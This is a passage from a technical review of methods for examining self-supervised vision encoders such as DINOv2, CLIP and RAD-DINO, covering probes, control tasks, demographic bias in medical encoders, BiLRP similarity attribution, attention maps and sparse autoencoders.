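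An examiner must also decide which part of the representation to probe, because a failed probe on the class token doesn't show that the patch tokens lack the information. When Kutluozen and colleagues averaged the patch tokens instead of using the class token, the score for small animals rose from 0.87 to 0.91, while that for the larger human figures fell from 0.89 to 0.77. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) similarly argues that signs of small lesions disappear when an encoder condenses an X-ray into one vector.

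### Control tasks and the power of the probe

A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, can find information that a linear one misses. But with enough training data it can also learn the property itself from any representation that preserves the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk and tested it on a language model called ELMo. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising which word has which label.

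A linear probe on ELMo's representations scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on a control task with random labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on parts of speech and more than 21 points on random labels, so the second probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of part-of-speech accuracy.

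Control tasks need items that recur, as words do, but photographs rarely recur exactly. For X-rays, an examiner could assign a random label to each patient and test the probe on new images of the same patients. However, the control score also depends on the representation, because a representation that makes the identity of a word or patient easy to read also makes the random labels easier to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks on similar grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the representation, which reflects both how hard the property is to learn and the final accuracy.

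### Depth and three-dimensional shape

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, chose a powerful probe deliberately, since they saw no reason why an encoder should store depth in linear form. Their probe is a small convolutional network that reads several layers of the frozen model and predicts, for every pixel, the distance to the surface or the direction it faces. These are some of their results on indoor scenes:

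| Model | Training signal | Typical depth error (metres) | Surface directions within 11.25° of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 0.33 | 62% |
| DeiT III | Category labels | 0.42 | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from captions | 0.48 | 58% |
| DINO | Unlabelled images | 0.51 | 49% |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden pixels | 0.66 | 45% |
| CLIP | Captions | 0.95 | 29% |

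The probe alone cannot explain DINOv2's score, because the same probe did badly with CLIP. El Banani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's representation gave the probe little beyond rough expectations, such as that the floor is close. Training on captions does not fully explain CLIP's weakness, because a convolutional CLIP model had an error of 0.53 metres, against 0.94 for a transformer trained on the same collection of captions. DINOv2's developers used the dataset behind these indoor scenes when they selected training images, so its result needs the same qualification as LingBot-Vision's.

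A model that can tell how far away a surface is in one picture may still fail to recognise the same surface from another angle. El Banani and colleagues tested this without a probe, by matching patches between pictures, much as DINOv3's developers later did. The models did well when the camera had moved a little but poorly when it had moved a lot, and Stable Diffusion dropped from among the best to among the worst. In pictures of chairs seen from different sides, Stable Diffusion tended to match a leg on the right of one picture with a leg on the right of the other, even when these were different legs. An average score over many angles, such as the one reported for DINOv3, can hide this kind of failure.

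The ranking of models also depends on the property being probed. *ImageNet3D* (2024) used linear probes to test for the direction an object faces. DINOv2 again came first, but MAE came second, and the differences between models were much smaller. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) likewise argues that depth and consistency between views are not always the best measures for comparing model families.

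### Which patches belong to the same object

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) probed pairs of patch tokens to test whether they indicate that two patches belong to the same object. A linear probe is poorly suited to this because it scores each patch separately and adds the two scores. If cat patches score high and dog patches score low, a mixed pair falls between a pair of cat patches and a pair of dog patches, so no single threshold can separate it from both. They therefore used σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b), where x and y are the two tokens. The matrices W₁ and W₂ reduce each token to a shorter list of numbers, and the dot product of the two lists measures how well they match.

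In the photographs, 72.6% of pairs came from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on the large DINOv2 model, making about two thirds fewer errors. It scored 84.2% on a transformer trained with ImageNet labels, 82.9% on CLIP and 76.3% on MAE. The transformer design alone therefore does not produce the ability to tell whether a pair comes from the same object. In DINOv2, this ability peaked about three quarters of the way through the network. In a test picture with several red cars, middle layers distinguished the cars from one another, while later layers increasingly represented them all as the same thing.

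Singal (2026) reports in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that a probe becomes less likely to recognise that two patches belong to the same object as the distance between them grows, until the probability levels off above zero. The pattern held for DINO and CLIP models, two datasets and three types of probe. This complicates the claim that these models represent whole objects, because Li and colleagues may have partly measured how closely neighbouring patches resemble each other in context. A baseline that guesses from distance alone would be a harder test than one that always answers "different".

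### Patients and hospitals

The most concerning properties in a medical encoder are often ones its developers did not intend it to represent. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined a proprietary chest X-ray encoder. Its training used disease labels extracted from radiology reports, so it is not an example of learning without labels. They found the directions along which its representations varied most and tested whether patient groups differed along them, without training a probe. On the first three directions, which mainly captured disease, 10 of 12 comparisons by sex or race showed a significant difference, compared with 4 for a conventional network trained for disease detection.

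Classifiers built on the encoder also performed unevenly. Compared with the average over all groups, they were 10.7% to 11.6% worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients, and 6.8% to 7.8% worse at recognizing X-rays with no abnormality in women. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the encoder may be unsafe for clinical use. They corrected for differences in age and disease between the groups, which strengthens the comparison. However, finding both kinds of difference in the same system does not prove that one caused the other.

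In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained linear probes to predict sex, age and race from the representations of encoders that learned without disease labels. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes on RAD-DINO, an X-ray encoder, scored 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age and 0.78 for race. Probes on DINOv2, a general-purpose model, scored 0.98, 0.85 and 0.76 on the same X-rays, so an encoder can capture most of this information without specialised medical training.

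They then applied an algorithm that removes the directions from which a linear classifier could read these properties. The linear probe's score for sex on RAD-DINO fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a probe with one hidden layer still scored 0.994. The more powerful probe is the relevant test of whether someone could misuse an encoder to infer a patient's sex, because that person could also use a nonlinear classifier.

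Pathology encoders also encode which hospital a tissue sample came from, through clues such as the staining, the scanner and the way the laboratory prepared the sample. De Jong and colleagues evaluated ten encoders in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) and found that all ten represented the hospital to a large extent. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten.

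De Jong and colleagues also compared how strongly the representations reflected cancer type and hospital. For each image, they took the 50 others with the most similar representations and counted how many showed the same type of cancer and how many came from the same hospital. Virchow2 was the only encoder with more matches for cancer type than for hospital. Larger training sets seem to help somewhat. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a later analysis of 20 encoders that found a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. None of the 20 was fully robust, and correcting both the stain colours and the representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals.

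### Predicting the representation from known concepts

All these probes test only for properties that someone has thought of. Laina and colleagues reversed the procedure in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022). They describe each image by a list y of known concepts and try to predict its representation from that list. To make this manageable, they first group the representations into clusters, so the probe has to predict only the cluster c. They then measure the mutual information between clusters and concepts, I(c; y) = H(c) − H(c | y), where H(c) is the uncertainty about an image's cluster and H(c | y) is the uncertainty that remains once the concepts are known.

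One cluster might contain white dogs on grass. "Dog", "white" and "grass" each apply to many images outside the cluster, but together they predict it well. Ordinary probes could test such combinations one by one, but most are too rare to provide enough examples. If the known concepts fail to predict a cluster, the encoder is grouping those images by something else. An examiner can look at the images to find out whether it is, for example, a harmless texture or the make of a scanner. Laina and colleagues found that training methods based on clustering generally produced more interpretable representations.

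Kutluozen and colleagues apply the same idea without clusters. They fit the best linear prediction, Wz + μ, of the representation f from the known properties z. They then calculate R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖², the share of the representation's variation that those properties explain. Position explained only 18% of the variation in the representation of the DINOv3 model whose probe had recovered 88% of the variation in position, and 2% for the untrained network.

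Twelve positions cannot explain everything in a list of 768 numbers. In one of the two drawing styles, any twelve properties could have explained at most 61% of it linearly, and the positions explained about a third of that maximum. Some of the rest reflects the direction people faced and their skin colour, which the reverse probe left out. The probe also misses anything that depends non-linearly on position. Results on photographs of celebrities were similar, but on two standard test sets the trained encoder scored higher than the untrained one with an ordinary probe and lower with the reverse probe. The reverse score is therefore hard to interpret without the maximum possible score and the untrained encoder's score.

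A probe may rely on a pattern that holds only in its training images. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on scenes in one of two drawing styles and tested it on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

### Traces of particular training images

An encoder can also retain details of individual training images. Meehan and colleagues tested for this in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023). They train two encoders of the same design on separate sets of images. They take an image from the first encoder's training set, such as a black swan on a lake, and cut out a piece that shows only water. They compare the first encoder's representation of this piece with its representations of other, labelled images. If the closest matches are mostly black swans, the background alone was enough to identify the object.

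Water and swans often appear together, so a correct answer might reflect general knowledge. The second encoder, which never trained on that picture, provides the baseline, and only the first encoder's additional accuracy counts as memorisation. Meehan and colleagues found that self-supervised models can memorise a considerable amount, enough to infer or visualise details of specific images. BYOL, which like DINO learns from a slowly averaged teacher, was much more resistant to memorisation than VICReg and Barlow Twins, though the researchers could not explain why. Because the test requires training an encoder twice, few examiners could afford to run it on a model as large as DINOv3.

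Later work found a related risk in the small classifiers that developers add to medical encoders. Askari and Golnari trained 200 classifiers on RAD-DINO's representations, each using a random half of the patients, and compared the scores for each patient's images between classifiers trained with and without that patient. An attack based on this difference identified a linear classifier's training images with an AUC of 0.69. The AUC rose to 0.91 for a classifier with one hidden layer and long training, although the two were about equally good at diagnosis. Shortening the second classifier's training brought the AUC back to 0.69. The most exposed patients tended to have unusual findings, and how clearly the encoder represented their sex, race or age made almost no difference. These results concern the patients used to train the classifiers, so they do not show how much RAD-DINO itself has memorized.

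### Readable information may go unused

A successful probe shows that information is available in the representation, but an application built on the encoder may not use it. Suppose the application computes its score from the representation h as v·h, and the probe reads a property along the direction w. Moving h along w changes the score in proportion to v·w. If v and w are at right angles, the score doesn't change, no matter how accurate the probe is.

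Askari and Golnari's results show that readability can be a poor predictor of harm. Sex was the easiest property to read from RAD-DINO, yet classifiers built on the model were about equally likely to misclassify sick men and sick women as healthy. Race was the hardest of the three properties to read, but the rate at which sick patients were misclassified as healthy was about 11 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

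Changing the representation gives better evidence that a classifier uses the information in it. When Askari and Golnari removed the linearly readable demographic information from another encoder, BiomedCLIP, the excess rate of missed disease in patients under 40 fell from 17 percentage points to 5. This suggests that the classifiers had been using information related to age. On RAD-DINO, the same step reduced the excess only from 14 points to 10, even though age had been easier to read from that encoder.

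## Tracing a similarity judgement to parts of the image

A probe can show that an encoder represents which hospital a tissue sample came from, but not which part of the image reveals the hospital. Attribution addresses that kind of question by dividing a model's output score among the parts of the input that produced it, usually as a heat map over the image. With a classifier, the choice of score is obvious. To find out why a network classified a picture as a tiger, an examiner explains the network's score for "tiger".

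An encoder trained without labels has no class score. It outputs hundreds or thousands of numbers with no agreed meaning, so a heat map for any one of them would be hard to interpret. Researchers therefore explain the similarity between two images instead. If the images have representations h and h′, their similarity is the dot product h·h′ = Σ_m h_m h′_m, where m runs over the units (the individual numbers) of the representation. The result is large when the same units have high values for both images. Image search uses such scores directly, and Kauffmann and colleagues point out that some classifiers use them indirectly. For instance, the output of a linear support vector machine equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the new image's similarities to the training images.

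### Comparing an image with itself

The simplest version needs only one image. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) keeps the image's representation f(x) fixed and defines a function, g(x̃) = f(x)·f(x̃), which gives a single number for any image x̃. An ordinary attribution method can then explain the value of g at x̃ = x. The dot product weights each unit of f(x̃) by its value in f(x), so units with high values count most and units at zero don't count.

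If the original method's scores add up to the output, the new scores do too: Σ_i b_i = ‖f(x)‖² − b₀, where b_i is the importance of pixel i and b₀ is a constant. Integrated gradients adds up each pixel's effect as a baseline picture (often blank) gradually turns into the real one. For this method, b₀ is the value of g for the baseline.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the idea by masking the pixels with the highest scores and measuring how far the representation moved. In three small models, including a SimCLR network for tiny photographs, masking these pixels moved the representation much further than masking random ones. They also made heat maps for single units in networks designed so that each unit would capture one factor, such as a shape's position or size. Even these maps were hard to interpret, which is a reason to explain the whole representation at once.

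A map of this kind shows which pixels contribute most to the representation of one image, but not what two images have in common. For example, the ribs may contribute heavily to the representation of every chest X-ray, while a printed letter accounts for the unusually high similarity between two of them.

### How BiLRP works

BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced, attributes a similarity to pairs of regions, one from each image. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the value of one unit and passes it back through the network a layer at a time. In each layer, a neuron receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

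R_j = Σ_k [a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik] R_k

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_jk is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the layer above, and R_k is the relevance of neuron k. When the relevance reaches the pixels, it forms a map of how much each pixel contributed to the unit's value. A common variant gives extra weight to positive connections, which makes the maps less noisy.

For two images, BiLRP proceeds as follows:

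1. Run both images through the encoder.
2. For each unit of the representation, use LRP to divide its value for the first image among the regions of that image, and do the same for the second image.
3. Multiply the share of every region in the first image by the share of every region in the second.
4. Add up these products over all units.

Region p in the first image and region q in the second therefore together contribute R(p, q) = Σ_m r_m(p) · r′_m(q), where r_m(p) and r′_m(q) are the two regions' shares of unit m.

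Suppose the representation has a single unit. In image A its value is 2, of which 1.5 comes from printed text and 0.5 from a truck. In image B its value is 3, with 2 from text and 1 from a truck. The similarity is 2 × 3 = 6, and it splits into four parts:

| | Text in B (2) | Truck in B (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Text in A (1.5) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Truck in A (0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

Half of the similarity comes from text alone, and only a twelfth from the trucks alone. The two mixed entries arise because the same unit responds to both text and trucks. They do not mean that the text looks like a truck, and they would be zero if the encoder had one unit for text and another for trucks. In a real network some shares are negative, so contributions from different units can cancel out.

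Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so researchers pool the results over small squares. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) uses squares of 15 by 15 pixels. Researchers usually draw the larger contributions as lines between the two pictures and leave out those close to zero, although many small contributions could add up to a considerable part of the score. The contributions are guaranteed to sum exactly to the similarity only in a certain type of network without bias terms, the constants that most networks add in each layer. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that their result does not need this condition.

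To test BiLRP against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. The network did this almost perfectly, so a correct explanation should link the matching digits and nothing else. BiLRP's explanations came closer to this than those of three simpler methods.

They then applied it to VGG-16, an older network trained with labels. When the network compared faces, its last layer of features relied on little more than the eyes or nose, while a middle layer used much more of the face. This suggested that the last layer had discarded details needed to tell people apart. Classifiers trained to identify 605 people supported this, with 62% accuracy using the middle layer and 19% using the last one.

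### COVID-19 and printed text

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to look for Clever Hans effects in encoders trained without category labels. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2025, but the numbers below come from the 2024 preprint. Their medical example was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. They combined two sets of chest X-rays to imitate the start of the pandemic, when few COVID-19 scans existed. The first set was 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none showing COVID-19. The second was 535 X-rays from a public collection on GitHub, which included both positive and negative cases.

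A linear classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH scan in the test set correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative GitHub scans. BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive scans to the annotations printed on both images. Heat maps for the classifier showed that annotations, mostly those in the upper right corner, also contributed to negative diagnoses. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the false positives to a mismatch between the annotations on negative GitHub scans and those on the NIH scans, which made up most of the negative examples.

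The 40% comes from only 25 scans, 10 of which the classifier got wrong, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The evidence that text caused these errors is also weaker than the evidence that it contributed to the similarity scores. The representations grouped the scans more by source than by diagnosis, and two collections can differ in contrast or image processing as well as in their annotations. Kauffmann and colleagues did not report repairing PubMedCLIP, a step that could have shown how many of the false alarms depended on the text.

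### Trucks, fish and a supervised baseline

The same study examined CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins, like SimCLR, learns by matching altered copies of an image, but it uses a different method to prevent all images from getting the same representation. For each of these encoders and for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, the researchers trained one linear classifier to distinguish eight kinds of truck and another to distinguish 16 kinds of fish. The table gives accuracy in percent.

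| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

BiLRP showed that CLIP's similarity between two photographs of garbage trucks depended on a text logo in the lower left corner of both. On the same photographs, SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. When Kauffmann and colleagues added a similar logo to all 400 test images, CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, or 18 images. The drop is small, but CLIP's errors are consistent with reliance on the logo. Of its mistakes on these images, 55.1% were other kinds of truck classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for each of the other encoders.

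In the fish images, the irrelevant cue was the person holding the fish. CLIP responded mainly to the person's face, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins to the body. People appear more often with some species than others, so a classifier can use their presence to guess the species. Kauffmann and colleagues selected the images with people and reweighted the classes to make this guess less useful. Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points for Barlow Twins, 3.6 for SimCLR and 2.0 for the supervised network. When the two self-supervised encoders misclassified an image, they put it in one of the six classes that most often include people more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

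The contrast is less clear for fish without people, where the supervised network lost 4.3 points and Barlow Twins only 2.0. Averaged over the two groups of images, the supervised network lost 3.2 points, CLIP 3.4, SimCLR 3.7 and Barlow Twins 4.8. The supervised network also had an advantage, since its ImageNet training had included labels for these same trucks and fish. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the network seemed overfitted to the task, because it matched trucks as a whole without distinguishing parts such as wheels and roofs.

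### The repair

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. A feature map is the grid of outputs that one filter produces as it passes over the image. Removing five maps raised accuracy on the trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original images stayed almost the same, at 85.2%. Removing just one map recovered 3.3 of the 4.5 lost percentage points. Removing 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2% on both sets of images, so the repair depends on removing the right number.

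The result covers only one cue and one task. Removing randomly chosen maps would be a useful control, and tests on other tasks would show what else CLIP loses. The repaired encoder should be harder to fool with misleading words placed in a picture, but the truck experiment did not test this. BIFOLD says only that such flaws can be removed "in some cases".

The study also explained anomaly scores used in factory inspection, which measure how much a product differs from flawless examples. One detector, D2Neighbors, compares an image's pixels with those of similar training images. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the real defects but also included parts of the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues converted the image into wave patterns of different frequencies and back. This leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP divide it among frequencies as well as pixels. Much of the background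 contribution came from the highest frequencies, which contain fine grain and noise.

They predicted that smoother images would cause trouble, and tested this by switching to a better method of shrinking the photographs. The share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score, which reflects both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring all images before training and use raised the score to 0.93. The switch also lowered the F1 score of PatchCore, a detector that uses a neural network, from 0.92 to 0.85, and blurring raised it to 0.96.

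### Training method or data

The truck and fish examples fit the view of Kauffmann and colleagues that such faults come more from the training method than from the data. A person in the centre of a photograph is likely to appear in both crops, and faces and written words often help to match an image with its caption. But CLIP also learned from different images than SimCLR and Barlow Twins did, so its reliance on logos could partly come from its data.

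D2Neighbors provides a cleaner comparison because only the distance formula changed. With the same training images, the F1 score fell by 0.19 when the detector added up absolute pixel differences, by 0.12 when it added up their squares, and by 0.08 when it added up their fourth powers. Higher powers give more weight to large differences, which often mark a real defect, and less to faint noise spread across the image. This is strong evidence about one simple detector, but little can be inferred from it about encoders.

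In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) come closer to the question by comparing vision transformers of the same design trained with labels, with DINO or as masked autoencoders. They remove one of the 196 patch tokens at a time and record how much the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls. They divide the average fall for patches outside the box around the object by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object. They found that the training method made a substantial difference. However, the surroundings are sometimes a reasonable clue, and removing one patch at a time may miss the effect of text that covers several patches.

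In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin and colleagues trained two small transformers on the same images in the same order. One used only DINO's image-level loss, and the other also used a patch-level loss. The white-noise pattern was strong in the last layer of the model trained with both losses and much weaker in the other. In the Base-size DINOv3, the 2% of directions in the last layer's keys that carry this pattern account for 65% of the variation between patches. An accurate explanation of the similarity between two patches could therefore mostly describe the model's own pattern rather than the photograph.

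Training data can also produce such faults when the training method stays the same. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned a JPEG compression setting to each ImageNet class and varied how many of the class's images used it. As the link between compression and class grew stronger, the trained networks responded more to compression. The make of camera also became easier to identify from their representations, although the experiment had not manipulated it. The researchers also trained networks with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. Camera differences impaired object recognition most in the network trained on the set with the strongest link between camera settings and subject.

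But the training method affected these results too. When Stojnić and colleagues added random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale during training, sensitivity to compression and cameras fell sharply. DINOv2 uses the same combination, and earlier work had ranked it among the least sensitive encoders. The training method seems to determine which of the cues available in the data the encoder learns. A map of image regions is poorly suited to finding a cue like compression, which affects the whole picture. Dividing the score among frequencies, as in the factory example, would be more likely to reveal it.

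The four encoders in the similarity study are also too closely related to support a claim about label-free training in general. All are ResNet-50s, PubMedCLIP is derived from CLIP, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins have similar training targets. The work on transformers supports the claim that the training method matters, but not the prediction that newer models rely on printed text or on people. There seems to be no published BiLRP study of DINOv2 or DINOv3.

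The method is probably not the obstacle. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), researchers have already applied BiLRP to text encoders. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) extends a related technique to pairs of caption phrases and image regions.

### Attention maps

An attention map takes much less computation than BiLRP, because a vision transformer computes attention whenever it processes an image. The object outlines that made DINO well known came from such maps. In each attention operation, the class token receives the sum Σ_i α_i v_i, where v_i is the vector that patch i supplies and α_i is its attention weight. The map is an incomplete explanation because it shows only α_i. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while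 one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4, although it looks three times fainter on the map.

In later layers, a patch token also contains information from elsewhere in the image, so a bright patch may not mean that the model used what is visible there. Darcet and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *DINO-QPM* (2026), found an extreme form of this problem. In DINOv2 and some other transformers, a few tokens had unusually large values and appeared as bright spots in the attention maps. These tokens tended to occur where the picture contained little information, and Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model used them to store information about the whole image. An examiner who saw such a spot on empty sky could easily mistake it for evidence that the model relied on the sky.

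Darcet and colleagues proposed adding register tokens, which belong to no part of the image and give the model somewhere else to store this information. Users discard them afterwards. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) notes that DINOv3 includes such tokens. DINOv3 still shows the white-noise pattern, so registers do not solve every problem of this kind. Even a clean attention map shows where one image's token drew information from, but does not explain why the encoder rates two images as similar. Maps between words and image regions in text-to-image generators have some of the same limits.

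### Checking the maps

A heat map can look convincing even when it doesn't reflect what the model learned. As Kang and colleagues recount, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some attribution methods produce plausible maps even for networks with random parameters. A method that mainly picks out edges will outline a truck in an image for almost any network, and a viewer may assume that the network recognised it.

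To apply the check to BiLRP, the examiner computes the map for the trained encoder, replaces the encoder's parameters with random ones and computes the map again. If the lines still connect the text in both pictures, they may reflect only the strong contrast of printed letters. In Kauffmann and colleagues' truck example, the maps for the same two photographs highlighted the logo in CLIP and the truck in SimCLR. This is indirect evidence against that explanation, because contrast alone would not explain the difference.

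A map that passes this check may still assign the wrong share of the similarity to each part of the image. An examiner can test this by changing the images. In the worked example, covering the text in image A should reduce the similarity from 6 to 1.5, and covering it in both images should reduce it to 0.5. A real network is less regular, so the figures would not match exactly, but if the similarity hardly changed, the explanation would probably be wrong.

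The grey box used to cover part of an X-ray can itself affect the result, because such boxes are unusual on X-rays. In a vision transformer, the examiner can avoid this by removing the patch tokens for that area, as Kang and colleagues do. A ResNet-50 needs a complete grid of pixels, so the examiner has to fill the gap and should try several fillings to see whether the result depends on the choice.

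## Splitting a representation into separate features

In the worked example of BiLRP, a single unit responded to both printed text and trucks, so part of the similarity score went to pairs of regions that look nothing alike. Real encoders have many units, or neurons, that respond to several unrelated patterns, and researchers call them polysemantic. An examiner who sees a high value in such a unit cannot tell which pattern caused it, and switching the unit off to suppress the text would also weaken the response to trucks.

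### More features than neurons

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. As Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of possible representations, and these directions overlap.

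Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent wheels, fur and printed text. It could represent a wheel as (1, 0), fur as (0, 1) and text as (0.7, 0.7). Each neuron responds to two features, but the two values together still identify which feature is present. The scheme fails when an image patch shows both a wheel and fur, because their sum, (1, 1), looks like strong text. It works only if features rarely occur together, which is plausible for small patches of a photograph.

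A larger representation, such as a list of 768 numbers, allows only 768 directions at exact right angles, but far more that come close. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of DINOv2, computed an arrangement of 32,000 directions in which every pair was within four degrees of a right angle. This shows that there is room for many nearly independent features, but not that a trained encoder uses the room this way.

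The linear representation hypothesis makes the stronger claim that an encoder's representations are sums of a few directions from such a set, and that each direction stands for something a person could recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a set can meet the mathematical conditions (many directions, nearly at right angles, few in use at once) without its directions meaning anything to people.

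### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for these directions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained one for each of six vision transformers, including DINOv2 and DINOv3. For models with 768 numbers per token, they used a dictionary of 7,680 features and allowed 38 of them to be active at a time. The procedure has five steps:

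1. Run the frozen encoder on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images and collect the patch tokens. With 196 tokens per image, this gives about 250 million lists x of 768 numbers.
2. Encode each token as u = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc. The matrix W_enc has one row of 768 weights per feature, so u contains 7,680 scores. The vector b_pre is usually close to an average token, and b_enc holds one constant per feature.
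3. Keep the K = 38 largest scores and set the rest to zero: z = TopK(u). About 0.5% of the features remain active.
4. Decode the result as x̂ = b_pre + Σ_k z_k d_k, where d_k is the direction of feature k in the original space.
5. Adjust the SAE's weights, but not the encoder's, to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖².

Step 3 makes the features informative. If the SAE could use all 7,680 scores, it could copy any list of 768 numbers perfectly using arbitrary directions. Because it can use only 38, it can reconstruct a token well only if the directions match patterns that recur across many tokens. The SAE learns these patterns without labels, so a person or another model has to name them afterwards. Each feature has a value at every patch, so an examiner can display it as a map over the image.

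Researchers often measure reconstruction quality by R², the share of the variation between tokens that the reconstruction preserves. A typical value for DINOv2 is just under 90%. The rest may be noise, but it may also contain weak signals that matter. The SAE is trained to minimize squared error, which favors reproducing patterns with large values, so it could easily leave out a faint trace of one hospital's scanner.

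Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), who developed the open-source toolkit *Prisma*, replaced CLIP's original representations with SAE reconstructions. In some layers this lowered the model's loss, possibly because the SAE had removed noise. Only some of their SAEs had this effect, and the researchers could not explain how.

### Choosing the settings

Published settings vary widely. The table compares those used by Colin and colleagues with those in Prisma, *Into the Rabbit Hull*, *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026).

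| Source | Encoder | Numbers per token | Features | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | DINOv2, DINOv3 and others | 768 | 7,680 | 38 | 0.5% |
| *From Activation to Intervention* | DINOv3 (Large) | 1,024 | 16,384 | 32 | 0.2% |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP (Base) | 768 | 49,152 | 64 | 0.13% |
| Ro and colleagues | CLIP (Base) | 768 | 24,576 | 30 | 0.12% |
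| *Into the Rabbit Hull* | DINOv2 (Base) | 768 | 32,000 | 8 | 0.025% |

For questions about an application, it is natural to examine the layer whose output the application uses, usually the last. An earlier layer may be better for other questions. For example, Li and colleagues' probe for whether patches belong to the same object worked best at a layer well before DINOv2's last.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the class token at all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. Features in the early layers were rarely active. At layer 24, most responded either to one ImageNet class or to many dissimilar ones. At layer 36, 90 features each responded to exactly the classes that make up a broader category, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 features matched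 a category almost perfectly. Only 6 of 491,520 random directions did so, and none of the encoder's own 61,440 units did. The SAEs clearly found structure that single neurons do not show, although only about one feature in a thousand met this strict test. Because these SAEs were trained only on class tokens, their features do not indicate where in the image a pattern occurs.

A larger dictionary can make finer distinctions, but it leaves more features to examine, and some may never become active. Ro and colleagues add a term, α‖e − ê‖², to the training loss to train the inactive features. Here e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, and ê is an estimate of that error produced by the inactive features.

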